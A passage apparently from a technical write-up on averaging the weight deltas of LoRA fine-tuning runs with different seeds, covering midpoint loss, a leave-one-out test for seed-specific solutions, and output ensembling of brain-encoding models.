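In real networks, the evidence on averaging is limited but fairly encouraging. The loss barely rose at the midpoint between the two mathematics runs with different seeds. The cosines between their deltas were 0.07 to 0.36, so moving to the midpoint removes 32% to 47% of a delta's squared length, and most of what was removed was unnecessary for that loss. But this test covered only two LoRA runs and one measure, and the results could differ with a dozen runs or a longer training stage.

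To check for discarded solutions, an investigator can add the average to the base model and test the behaviour, then do the same with each run's remainder, Δₛ minus the average. If the average produces the behaviour and the remainders don't, the shared part is sufficient and the seed-specific parts are probably drift as far as this behaviour is concerned. If the remainders produce it too, the runs contain separate solutions, and a change shouldn't be deleted just because it is seed-specific. The average should leave out the run under test, since it would otherwise include part of that run's own solution, which the subtraction would then remove from the remainder.

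Averaging the models' outputs avoids the problem because it leaves every solution intact, but it requires running every model in the average. It suits someone who wants better predictions rather than a smaller delta. The best single brain-encoding model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the measured responses on validation data. Averaging the predictions of the best 15 models raised this to 0.347, and using all 261 raised it only to 0.348.
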